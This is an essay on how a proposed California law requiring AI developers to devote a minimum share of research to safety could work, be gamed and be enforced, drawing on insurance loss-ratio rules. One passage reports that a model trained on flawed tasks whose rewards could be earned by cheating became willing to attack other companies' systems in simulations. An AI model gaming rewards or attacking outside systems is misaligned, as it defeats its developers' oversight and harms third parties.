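Becker, a Democrat, announced the Frontier AI Safety Act in the fall of 2026. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The bill would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, a report by the San Francisco public radio station KALW.

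KALW doesn't give the percentage or say whether it would apply to money, staff or computing power. It also doesn't define safety research or mention a penalty. Any of these other details could matter more than the percentage, as the definition of care did for insurers when regulators excluded the cost of processing claims.

It's also unclear whether the bill has been introduced. KALW's headline says Becker is about to introduce it, but the article's text describes it as already introduced. The headline is probably right, because legislators return and can propose new bills on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

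Becker told KALW that people don't always know why AI systems do what they do, and asked who would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. That is a reason to want more safety research, but it doesn't show how much is enough or why the amount should depend on a company's research budget.

The bill would go further than California's existing law. Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety problems to the state (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). At a hearing on October 27, legislators promised a broad package of new AI bills for the next session.

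Governor Gavin Newsom released his own recommendations in November. Those CalMatters lists include testing by licensed auditors, emergency shutdowns and limits on using AI to design AI, but no minimum for safety spending. The closest would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, an activity the state considers risky, but wouldn't require them to spend anything on making it safer. The recommendations aren't binding and would need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

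An earlier order from Newsom raised the idea of a mandatory share, but for a different purpose. According to Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption*, it told a state agency to recommend ways to change companies' incentives, which could include making them direct part of their AI revenue to "beneficial deployments" of the technology. A company could comply with such a rule by paying for AI tools in schools, for example, without doing any safety research.

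### The one-third proposals

The best-known proposal is that leading AI developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, called for this in October 2023. The group also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

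Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a similar appeal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This would include understanding how models reach their answers, testing for dangerous abilities and helping society withstand misuse.

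The paper described this as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. But a company that spent the rest of its budget on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. The authors also estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Companies don't publish all their research, so this figure is a poor measure of their budgets, but it does support the claim that safety was a small part of the field.

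Neither appeal is a reason to choose one-third rather than a quarter or a half. Congress had more information when it chose 80 and 85 percent for insurers, because many states already had minimum loss ratios and insurers had been reporting their claims and premiums for decades. Most insurers also already met their minimum when it took effect. A one-third minimum would have been a much bigger change for most developers, if their budgets were anything like the publication figures.

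Both appeals were for voluntary commitments or public funding, and neither cited the medical loss ratio as a model. KALW doesn't mention it in connection with Becker's bill either.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

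The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it might sound. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by then, it was promising 20 units for the work. If its capacity later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2 percent of the total. The pledge also set no schedule, so OpenAI could have provided a steady amount each year or left most of it until the fourth year.

The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

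Those sources could have been mistaken, and outsiders had no published accounts to check them against. Leike's statement supports the general complaint but gives no number. Becker's bill would address part of this problem by requiring public reports and outside verification. The bill would still need to specify what the safety share is a percentage of, because a company could keep a promise like OpenAI's in full while safety's share of its work shrank every year.

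### Why require a share?

The economic argument for a minimum is that a developer pays the full cost of its safety research but gets only part of the benefit. Some of that research makes its products better. But if a dangerous model causes a disaster, many of the people harmed will never have been customers, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that moves staff and computing power to safety may fall behind one that doesn't, whereas a legal minimum would apply to both.

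The amount required by a percentage rule also rises automatically as companies grow. In September 2026, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called for a verified agreement to pace AI development until safety research catches up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office. A safety share responds to the same concern without stopping anyone's research, but it would narrow the gap only once. A developer that raised its safety share from 10 to 20 percent would go from spending nine times as much on other research as on safety to spending four times as much. After that, both budgets could grow at the same rate indefinitely.

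The main objection is that the same percentage would apply to all research, whatever its risks. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, and their colleagues propose an alternative in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and wait until developers crossed that threshold before giving them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

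Fist and colleagues also list criteria for good policy, and a safety share meets some better than others. They want rules that cost little if the risks turn out to be small, but a third of every large developer's research budget would be a large cost. They also want rules that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A share does well on this criterion, because a developer that already spends enough on safety wouldn't have to change anything, while its less cautious rivals would have to spend more.

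Their approach depends on the government recognizing the danger in time, and some safety research takes years. With a fixed share, that work would start earlier, even if some of the spending proved unnecessary.

A minimum could also penalize efficiency. In the American Academy of Actuaries' example, an insurer that managed care well had lower claims, charged less and still failed the ratio. Similarly, a developer that found a way to test its models at half the cost might have to spend the savings on other safety work. That could be useful if many good safety projects needed money. But if there weren't enough experienced researchers to run them, a sudden requirement to spend billions more could mostly raise salaries.

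### A tax credit instead

A 2025 proposal would use a tax credit to encourage AI security research beyond what companies already do. The credit would apply only to increases in spending on qualifying research. If the rate were 20 percent, a developer that raised its spending from $1 billion to $1.5 billion would get $100 million back, so the extra research would cost it $400 million.

A credit rewards each additional dollar a company spends on safety research, even if it already does a lot, whereas a minimum share gives it no reason to do more once it complies. But developers could ignore the credit, and those that care least about safety seem the most likely to. Taxpayers would also pay for part of the research that some companies would have added anyway.

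Both the credit and a mandatory share need a definition of the research that qualifies. The credit also needs a reliable figure for what the company spent before, so that it pays only for an increase. But an overly narrow definition would do less harm under the credit, because a company doing valuable research would lose a subsidy, while under a mandatory share it could be breaking the law.

### What a share would limit

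The insurance minimum limits what an insurer can keep for overhead and profit. A safety share based on research spending wouldn't limit profit at all. It would limit how much other research a developer could do for each dollar it spent on safety:

> Maximum other research = safety research × (1 − minimum share) ÷ minimum share

With a minimum of 20 percent, each dollar of safety research allows $4 of other research. With one-third, it allows $2. A developer with a research budget of $10 billion, of which $1 billion goes to safety, could meet a 20 percent minimum in any of these ways:

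| What the developer does | Safety research | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (10 percent, below the minimum) | $1 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion |
| Moves money to safety | $2 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Adds money for safety | $2.25 billion | $9 billion | $11.25 billion |
| Cuts other research | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |

The last option adds no safety research, but it might reduce risk more than the others if the canceled work would have produced more dangerous systems. It's also the least likely, since few developers would choose to halve their research while their rivals carried on. They would be more tempted to keep doing the other work but stop classifying some of it as research.

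### The two rules side by side

| | Medical loss ratio | AI safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Better value for premiums and clearer accounts | Less risk to the public |
| Numerator | Claims and quality improvement | Safety research |
| Denominator | Premiums, minus taxes and fees | Research spending or computing power |
| Evidence of delivery | Bills for treating identified patients | Payroll, computer logs, papers and test results |
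| Who receives a shortfall | Customers, or the government in Medicare | No obvious recipient |
| Sanction | Mostly the rebate, plus contract penalties in Medicare | Not reported for Becker's bill |

The rules are most alike in structure. Both let a company decide how to spend the money within a broad category, and both measure spending instead of results. A developer could pay for a lot of safety research without making its models much safer, just as an insurer can pay for a lot of care without making its members much healthier.

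### The denominator

Outsiders can't confirm an AI developer's research budget as directly as customers can confirm what they paid in premiums. But companies listed on American stock exchanges report research and development costs in audited accounts. These would be more useful for checking a company that does little besides AI than one like Google, whose accounts combine AI with research on many other products.

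Other proposed laws already use similar figures, such as revenue and AI spending, to decide which companies they cover. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post on the federal FRONTIER Act, reports that the bill's strictest requirements would apply to developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Anthropic's policy framework would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their AI research costs exceed $1 billion a year, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

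Spending doesn't have to be measured nearly as precisely for a threshold as for a share. If a developer spent $15 billion over three years, a $1 billion error in measuring that spending wouldn't change whether the FRONTIER Act's top tier applied to it. Under a 20 percent minimum, the same error would change the amount of safety research it owed by $200 million.

Using computing power as the base would avoid some accounting problems, because a developer can measure how many chips it used and for how long. But it would make experiments that use a lot of computing power look more important than those that use little. A researcher who spends a year studying why a model deceives people may use very little, while one large training run can use an enormous amount. A developer could therefore employ hundreds of safety researchers and still fall far short of the required share.

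Training runs would also make the ratio jump from year to year. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on safety and $8 billion on other research in most years, for a share of 20 percent. In a year when a large run raises the other research to $12 billion, its share falls to 14.3 percent, even though its safety spending hasn't changed. A three-year average would soften this, as it does for insurers, but it would also let a developer put off safety spending until after it released the model, when that spending would be less useful.

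### Evidence that the work took place

A medical claim records the patient, the date, the treatment and the price, and the doctor or hospital has a matching record. An auditor can compare the two, and the patient knows whether the treatment happened. Insurers have still inflated their claims, mainly through estimates of unpaid bills and through the prices they pay companies under the same ownership. But inventing an operation at an unrelated hospital would be plain fraud and fairly easy to detect.

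Safety research is harder to identify than medical care because no patient receives it. Payroll records can show that a developer employed a researcher, and computer logs can show that her experiment ran for three weeks on 1,000 chips, but neither shows whether the experiment was for safety. A test of how well a model finds flaws in software could help the developer prevent cyberattacks or sell the model to security companies, and may well do both.

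The closest match to safety spending in the insurance rule is quality improvement, which also depends on what the company says an activity is for. Quality improvement is less than 1 percent of the spending that counts for insurers, while nearly all the spending in a safety share would depend on that kind of judgment. This is the biggest weakness in the comparison, so the insurance rule's fairly good record on relabeled overhead is weak evidence of how a safety share would fare.

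Some safety work leaves evidence that outsiders can check. A developer can publish a paper, pay an independent laboratory to test a model, or release a tool that other companies use. Regulators could give more weight to this spending, but then companies would have less reason to do sensitive work they can't publish, such as research on how a model might help someone build a weapon.

California is already building a system of outside checks that could support a safety share. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two new state laws. One creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors. However, these organizations would mainly test models and check compliance with the law. To verify a safety share, they would also need accountants with access to the company's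 books and researchers who can judge what an experiment was for.

The auditors would also need to be independent. Government examiners check insurers' filings, but AI developers often choose their own evaluators. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters reports that the November recommendations ask the state to consider assigning auditors itself, which would remove much of that pressure. Independence would matter even more for a safety share than for a safety test, because so much would depend on the auditor's judgment.

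### Who would get the money?

When an insurer misses the minimum, its customers have paid for care that it didn't provide, so they get the refund. A developer that spends too little on safety hasn't overcharged its customers in the same way. Suppose a developer with a $10 billion research budget spends $1.5 billion on safety under a 20 percent minimum. Under the insurance formula, it would owe $500 million. Refunding that to its customers would be a discount on a less safe company's products, which might attract more customers.

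Medicare Advantage offers a better model, because a plan that falls short pays the government rather than its members. A state could use a developer's $500 million to fund safety research at universities and nonprofits, so the public would still get some of the research the law was meant to produce. The November recommendations include a small step in this direction. They propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. But CalCompute is meant to widen access to AI, and CalMatters doesn't describe it as a safety program.

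If a developer had to pay its whole shortfall into a research fund, it would usually do better to spend the money on safety itself, because it could choose the projects, keep the staff and use the results in its products. An insurer gets no such advantage from paying an unrelated hospital instead of paying a rebate. Developers could therefore have a stronger incentive to meet the requirement than insurers do, although some of that incentive would be to find safety projects that are also good for business.

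### Sanctions and delay

A fixed fine would be much weaker. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, capped penalties at $1 million per violation. If a safety share carried the same penalty and regulators treated a year's shortfall as one violation, the developer in the example could pay $1 million and avoid spending $500 million on safety research. The penalty would have to rise with the shortfall for a minimum share to have much effect, or else put something else the company values at risk, as Medicare does when it bars a plan from taking new members.

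A federal law could also override parts of the bill. According to Baker Botts, a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would replace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the final wording, it might also override the public reports and independent verification in Becker's bill. If so, California would have little means of enforcing the bill's minimum.

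Even a large penalty might come too late. Anthem's customers in Colorado waited about three and a half years for the rest of their rebates, but a late refund still gives them most of what they lost. Much of the value of safety research, however, depends on when it happens. If an examiner discovered in 2030 that a developer had spent too little on safety in 2027, the company could pay the difference with interest, but it would already have released the models that the missing research might have made safer.

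## How could an AI developer meet a safety share without adding safety?

The easiest way would probably be to relabel research the developer was already doing. Much of the work that makes an AI model safer also makes it a better product, so a developer could often describe the same project as safety or as product development. It could also assign more of its shared costs to safety, arrange its computing contracts so that safety looks expensive, run costly experiments of little value, or move other research outside the rule's scope.

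No AI developer has had to meet a legal safety share yet. The evidence that companies respond in these ways comes from insurers, and applying it to AI is inference. The evidence about AI developers is mostly about their opportunities to do the same, such as sharing computers between projects and buying computing power from their own investors.

### Closing a gap of $0.5 billion

Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion of its $10 billion research budget on safety. If the law requires a safety share of at least 20 percent, the developer is $0.5 billion short. The table shows several ways to reach exactly 20 percent.

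| What the developer does | Reported safety research | Reported other research | Actual increase in useful safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (15 percent) | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | None |
| Moves $0.5 billion from other research to safety | $2 billion | $8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Adds $0.625 billion of new money for safety | $2.125 billion | $8.5 billion | $0.625 billion |
| Relabels $0.5 billion of other research as safety | $2 billion | $8 billion | None |
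| Spends $0.625 billion of new money on experiments of little value | $2.125 billion | $8.5 billion | Little or none |
| Moves $2.5 billion of other research outside the rule | $1.5 billion | $6 billion | None |

New safety spending has to exceed the gap because it also enlarges the budget to which the 20 percent applies. A developer that closes the gap by moving research outside the rule has to move five times as much as it would have to relabel as safety, since each $1 billion removed from the budget lowers the required safety spending by only $200 million.

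Under a one-third minimum, each dollar falsely counted as safety would permit $2 of other research instead of $4, but the developer would need to miscount many more dollars. Its gap would be $1.83 billion, which is more than it now spends on safety and would be much harder to hide.

### Relabeling work that also improves the product

Insurers relabeled some overhead as quality improvement, but quality improvement spending is less than 1 percent of premiums. In AI, the overlap between safety and ordinary product work is much larger.

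For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control, but it also gives customers what they pay for. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common AI safety tests, known as benchmarks, measured anything separate from general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety test.

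One of the tests, MT-Bench, uses 80 conversation questions to measure how well a model gives answers people prefer. Its correlation with the capability score was 78.7 percent, higher than the 67.5 percent average correlation among the capability tests themselves. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

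The study tested models that are now old, and it measured test scores instead of budgets, so it isn't evidence that any developer has inflated its safety spending. But it shows that a regulator shouldn't accept a better score on such a test as proof that safety research took place.

Some safety work is easy to tell apart from product work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in dangerous fields but also prevents some beneficial uses of the same knowledge. A developer would be unlikely to do this to improve its product. However, a definition of safety work that covered only work with a commercial cost would exclude a lot of valuable research.

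Existing definitions of AI safety are much broader. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that includes tools to make AI systems work "safely and reliably". Under that wording, a developer could count almost any project that reduced its model's mistakes as safety work. The paper groups safety research into three kinds, one of which is empirical research to understand current AI systems. That research can help a developer build a stronger model as well as a safer one.

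Developers already choose what to call safety research in their own publications. Amazon's safety framework lists its "AGI SF Lab" among its investments in AI safety, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can. Amazon wasn't reporting to a regulator, so this isn't evidence of gaming. But under a safety share, someone would have to decide how much of that lab's budget counted.

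#### Would 150 engineers count?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a harder case for a definition of safety. In April 2026, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

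This changed what people did, so it wasn't relabeling, but much of the work is hard to classify. One result was that fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing customer data or model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The same project therefore protected both the weights, which can stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model, and customer data, which any software company must protect.

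Experts also disagree about whether security belongs under safety. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), the *International AI Safety Report* includes preventing malicious use in its definition of safety. The paper argues for separating the two fields, with safety research covering areas such as ethical alignment and security research covering defenses against attackers. The engineers' security work might count as safety only under the report's broader definition. Keeping a service running for customers probably shouldn't count under either definition.

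Moving the engineers would relabel fairly little money. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and the move lasted three months, the total would be $37.5 million, less than a tenth of the example developer's gap. The developer could relabel much more spending on computing power.

Part of that computing power goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as broken instructions or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Fixing these problems should improve the product, and it also benefits safety. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty sets of tasks, the model became willing to attack other companies' systems in simulations.

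A developer that already spent $0.5 billion a year maintaining such tasks before the law could close its entire gap by calling the work safety research. It could defend the label with good evidence, even though it would have funded the work without the law.

#### A narrower definition or compulsory publication

After insurers relabeled overhead as quality improvement, CMS limited that category to directly related expenses. HHS estimated the savings for insurance customers before the limit took effect, so its estimate isn't evidence that the limit worked. A similar limit would stop an AI developer from counting office rent or executives' salaries as safety research. It wouldn't solve the larger problem of deciding which work counts as safety, because the salary of a researcher who improves instruction-following is a direct cost of that work whether the aim is safety or a better product.

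AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes a way to avoid judging the purpose of research. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that developers devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to use this computing power to make its models more capable, because it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

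A developer might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the findings less relevant to the models it sells. AI Futures Project therefore suggests letting outside auditors approve some redactions. It also suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if developers effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it to perhaps 25 percent if the system worked.

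These percentages apply to all of a developer's computing power, including what it uses to serve customers, so they aren't comparable with a share of research spending. The full proposal would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving 5 percent for capability research.

Requiring publication seems a better answer to relabeling than a narrower definition alone. But it wouldn't help much with work that a developer was happy to publish anyway. The insurance rule also has no close counterpart, since CMS publishes insurers' totals but rivals don't benefit from an insurer's misclassified spending.

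The overlap matters for setting the share as well as enforcing it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that must fix the division of a developer's computing power before it knows how safety research works. In his main comparison, this uncertainty adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if safety research doesn't advance capabilities, but up to 5.9 points if it might. These figures come from assumptions, not observations of developers, but they suggest that research on how far safety work improves capabilities would be worth funding.

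### Dividing shared staff and computing power

Even with a perfect definition of safety research, a developer would have to divide the costs that safety and other research share, and it could count too much as safety. The same researcher may work on both in one week, using the same data and computers. Insurers had similar discretion when they estimated unpaid claims, and some overstated those claims when they risked owing a rebate.

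AI developers use much of their computing power for more than one purpose. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's research and its customers draw on the same pool. The company hasn't said how it divides that pool. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, but that figure doesn't separate out safety spending.

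Suppose $5 billion of the example developer's budget pays for shared staff and computers, and a fair division would assign 15 percent of that to safety. If the developer assigns 25 percent instead, its reported safety spending rises by $0.5 billion and it meets the minimum, even though nobody's work has changed. Researchers' estimates of how they spent their time could easily produce a difference of 10 percentage points.

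The developer could also charge its more expensive computing time to safety experiments and its cheaper time to everything else, without changing how many chips each kind of research gets. Anthropic says short-term computing power, which it buys when demand exceeds its reserved capacity, typically costs more per unit. A rule could prevent this cost shifting by requiring the developer to charge all projects the company's average cost for each type of chip.

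Researchers proposed a clawback that would collect any missing rebate from insurers once the late medical bills had arrived. The federal rule had no automatic clawback as of 2021, so there is no record of how well one would work.

Developers could correct their reported figures later for only some AI costs. If a developer reported the computing power it planned to give its safety teams, it could later correct the figure using logs of what they actually used. This would have helped with OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. But no later bill would show how a researcher had divided her time, or whether a shared experiment was mainly for safety. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

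The best safeguard is probably to require developers to keep records as they work, such as a label on each large computing job, and to use a fixed method for dividing shared costs. A developer could still choose its labels strategically, but it would have to do so before it knew how much safety spending it needed at the end of the year.

### Computing power from a parent or investor

Kakani and colleagues found that Medicare drug plans raised the prices they paid their own pharmacies after the plans' minimum ratio took effect. If an AI developer's parent or sister company owned the data centers, the developer could try the same by paying that company more for computing power.

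An AI developer would gain less from paying inflated prices to a related company. An insurer divides its claims by its premiums, so a higher price from a related clinic raises only the numerator. A safety share divides safety research by all research, so a general increase in the price of computing power raises both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the example developer buys $1 billion of computing power for safety and $6 billion for other research. If its parent raised all those prices by 10 percent, the share would still be about 15 percent.

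For the developer to meet the minimum, the supplier would have to charge different prices for the two uses. It could raise its charge for safety computing by 50 percent, from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and cut its charge for other computing by about 8 percent, from $6 billion to $5.5 billion. The total bill would stay at $7 billion, but the developer would report $2 billion of safety research in a $10 billion budget.

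This method wouldn't require common ownership, because the supplier would get the same money either way. In that respect, it would be easier than tunneling is for insurers, who lose any extra money they pay to an unrelated hospital. Kakani and colleagues suspect a similar exchange in drug purchasing, in which an insurer could accept smaller rebates from a manufacturer in return for cheaper supplies for its own pharmacies. They couldn't see the prices needed to test for it.

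AI developers and their suppliers already have close financial ties. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9 percent, and Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic also owes Google, another investor, at least $114.5 billion through 2033.

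Anthropic warned investors that relying on a few partners and suppliers could create conflicts of interest, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The warning was about access to computing power, and it is not evidence that the companies distort prices.

Amazon's 9 percent stake in Anthropic wouldn't give Anthropic much reason to overpay Amazon. If Anthropic paid Amazon an extra $100 million, Amazon would bear about $9 million of the cost as a part owner, and Anthropic's other owners would bear the remaining $91 million. An insurer has a much stronger incentive to overpay a clinic with the same parent, because the parent keeps all the money. The closest AI equivalent is a company such as Google, which both develops models and runs the computers they use.

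A rule for related companies might not cover a developer's investors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Amazon and Google get nonvoting shares in Anthropic, while the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the voting power on normal matters. If the law defined a related company as one that controls the developer, the rule would not cover Amazon or Google.

Brookings and Kakani et al. proposed tying payments between an insurer and its related companies to the prices that unrelated companies pay. Regulators haven't added this test to the medical loss ratio, so nobody knows how well it would limit tunneling. A market price would be easier to find for computing power than for many medical services, because large developers buy from several suppliers. But their contracts differ in length, chip type and guaranteed capacity.

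A simpler safeguard would require the supplier to charge the same price for the same computing power, whatever the developer used it for. This would defeat the two-price contract, and the regulator would not need to know the market price or trace the supplier's owners. Measuring the share in computing time would have the same effect, although it would undervalue research that depends more on people than on chips.

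### Expensive experiments of little value

A developer could also spend money on safety research without learning much. It could repeat an experiment many times, use a far larger model than the question required, or test for dangers it already knew were absent. Its records would still accurately describe the work.

In a partial parallel from insurance, Cicala and colleagues found that claims rose by about 7 percent at insurers below the minimum, which could reflect better coverage, weaker cost control or both. Extra claims up to the minimum cost those insurers nothing because they would otherwise have paid the money out as rebates.

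An AI developer usually has a weaker reason to waste money. In the example, padding the safety budget costs it $0.625 billion, the same as useful research would. A selfish developer should therefore either fund the useful research or save the money by relabeling existing work.

Padding becomes more attractive if good safety researchers are scarce or their findings might delay a product. One large experiment can spend a lot of money with few researchers, and a developer can choose a question whose answer won't inconvenience anyone. Padding also costs less when chips are idle. Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon for minimum amounts of computing power whether it uses them or not, so a developer with similar contracts could run pointless safety experiments on spare capacity at little extra cost. At present, though, Anthropic reports that customers want more computing power than it has.

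A regulator can't identify padding from cost alone. In its experiment with faulty training tasks, Anthropic trained a large model to misbehave. This tested an important explanation for real incidents, though an accountant might consider it wasteful. The regulator would need scientific reviewers to distinguish it from an equally costly experiment from which the developer learned nothing.

The medical loss ratio offers no model for preventing wasteful safety spending, because CMS examiners don't check whether an insurer overpaid for care. An AI regulator could reject worthless experiments, much as utility regulators reject unjustified costs. But that would give officials a lot of influence over research, and because many worthwhile experiments fail, officials could mistake them for worthless ones.

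Letting developers donate computing power to independent safety groups would require less judgment. AI Futures Project would let developers meet its minimum this way. The recipients would choose the experiments, and they would have more reason to use the computing power well than a developer trying to fill a quota. They would need to be independent of the developer, or donations could become another way of giving resources to a related organization.

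### Moving other research out of the calculation

A developer can raise its safety share without changing its safety research by making the rest of its budget look smaller. The example developer would have to exclude $2.5 billion of its $8.5 billion in other research. That is a lot, but it might be possible if the law defined research narrowly or covered only one company in a larger group.

Insurers have less opportunity to do this, because their customers know what they paid in premiums. The insurance studies don't show how a company behaves when it can choose much of its own denominator, so this route is harder to judge than the others.

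A developer could, for instance, classify late-stage model training as product development, or count the AI systems that help its employees write code as an office expense. Tom's Hardware groups Anthropic's internal use of Claude with training and research, and one boundary would lie between that internal use and the other two. If the example developer's budget included $2.5 billion of internal use and the law accepted it as a business expense, the developer would immediately meet the required safety share.

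A developer could also have another company do the work. AI Futures Project describes a version of this in its proposal to reserve computing power for customers. A developer could sell model access to an outside company, which would use the model to produce training data and send it back. The developer would then report the computing power as customer service, even though it had helped train the next model. To prevent this, AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and have auditors check.

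Coverage thresholds could also let a developer avoid part of the requirement. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would exempt developers whose AI revenue and research spending are both below set amounts. If a safety share used similar thresholds and treated each subsidiary separately, a parent company could move some of its research into subsidiaries that stayed below them.

The obvious safeguard is to calculate the share for the whole corporate group, starting from the research costs in its consolidated accounts. Kakani and colleagues recommend oversight across related companies for a similar reason, and extend the argument to energy, telecommunications and other industries where companies' revenue depends on the costs they report. A group-wide calculation would cover research done in a subsidiary but not research bought from an independent company, so the law would have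 to include purchased research and data too.

### Developers above the minimum

A developer that already spends $3 billion of a $10 billion budget on safety could move $1 billion to other research and still meet a 20 percent minimum. That cut would be legal and could cancel out gains at two companies like the one in the example.

Callaghan and colleagues found that insurers above their minimum tended to move down toward it, though chance could explain part of the pattern. A safety share could give AI companies a similar incentive, but the size of the effect is harder to predict. Companies that now spend more on safety than their rivals do so without a legal requirement, perhaps because their leaders believe in it or because it attracts staff and customers. Those reasons would remain, but managers who wanted the money for something else could point out that the government considered 20 percent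 enough.

Public reports would make a fall from 30 to 20 percent visible, which might deter some developers, but insurers' filings are also public, and that didn't prevent the downward movement Callaghan and colleagues observed. A law could also require developers to explain any large reduction, or offer a tax credit for spending above the minimum. Requiring every company to maintain its highest past share would be a mistake, because it would discourage developers from temporarily raising safety spending in an emergency.

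### Examinations and sanctions

Each of these routes is more attractive if the developer expects nobody to check. Federal examiners have recovered missing rebates from insurers, but their examinations have been infrequent and slow. That record doesn't show how much misreporting the examinations prevent.

A law limited to the largest AI developers would cover few companies, so regulators could examine each one much more often. Several proposals include outside reviewers. The federal Frontier Act would create an official who could license independent organizations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by registered evaluators, Baker Botts reports. Neither description includes checking a safety budget, which would require people who understand both accounting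 and AI research.

Employees could help them. A patient can't tell whether an insurer counted its office rent as quality improvement, but a safety researcher may well know that her team's new budget paid for someone else's product work. AI Futures Project suggests that whistleblower interviews, legal protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties for companies might be enough to verify how developers use computing power reserved for customers, but it would prefer auditors with extensive access. Both interviews and auditors would be useful for a safety share, since computer logs don't record why someone ran an experiment.

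In principle, Medicare's escalating sanctions are the part of the insurance precedent most worth copying. Regulators have rarely had to ban enrollment, which could mean that the threat works, or that plans near the minimum found ways to raise their ratios, as Kakani and colleagues' findings on pharmacy prices suggest.

Medicare bars a plan from taking new members only after three years below the minimum, a delay that could be far too long for AI. Gan cites forecasts with a median of 9 to 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. If those forecasts are even roughly right, a developer could underspend for that whole period without facing a serious penalty. Quarterly reports and a payment for each quarter's shortfall would suit AI better.

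Lawmakers might reserve stronger sanctions for false reporting. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties if the company didn't comply. Missing a spending target wouldn't necessarily create such a risk. A law could instead require developers to make up an honest shortfall and punish them for deliberately concealing one, which would give them a reason to admit they had missed the minimum.

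### Why a minimum might still help

Gaming would weaken a minimum share but not necessarily make it useless. Suppose auditors miss up to $0.5 billion of relabeled research in a $10 billion budget. This would in effect lower the minimum from 20 to 15 percent. The example developer could then comply without doing anything new, but a developer that spent only $0.2 billion on safety would still have to spend another $1.3 billion.

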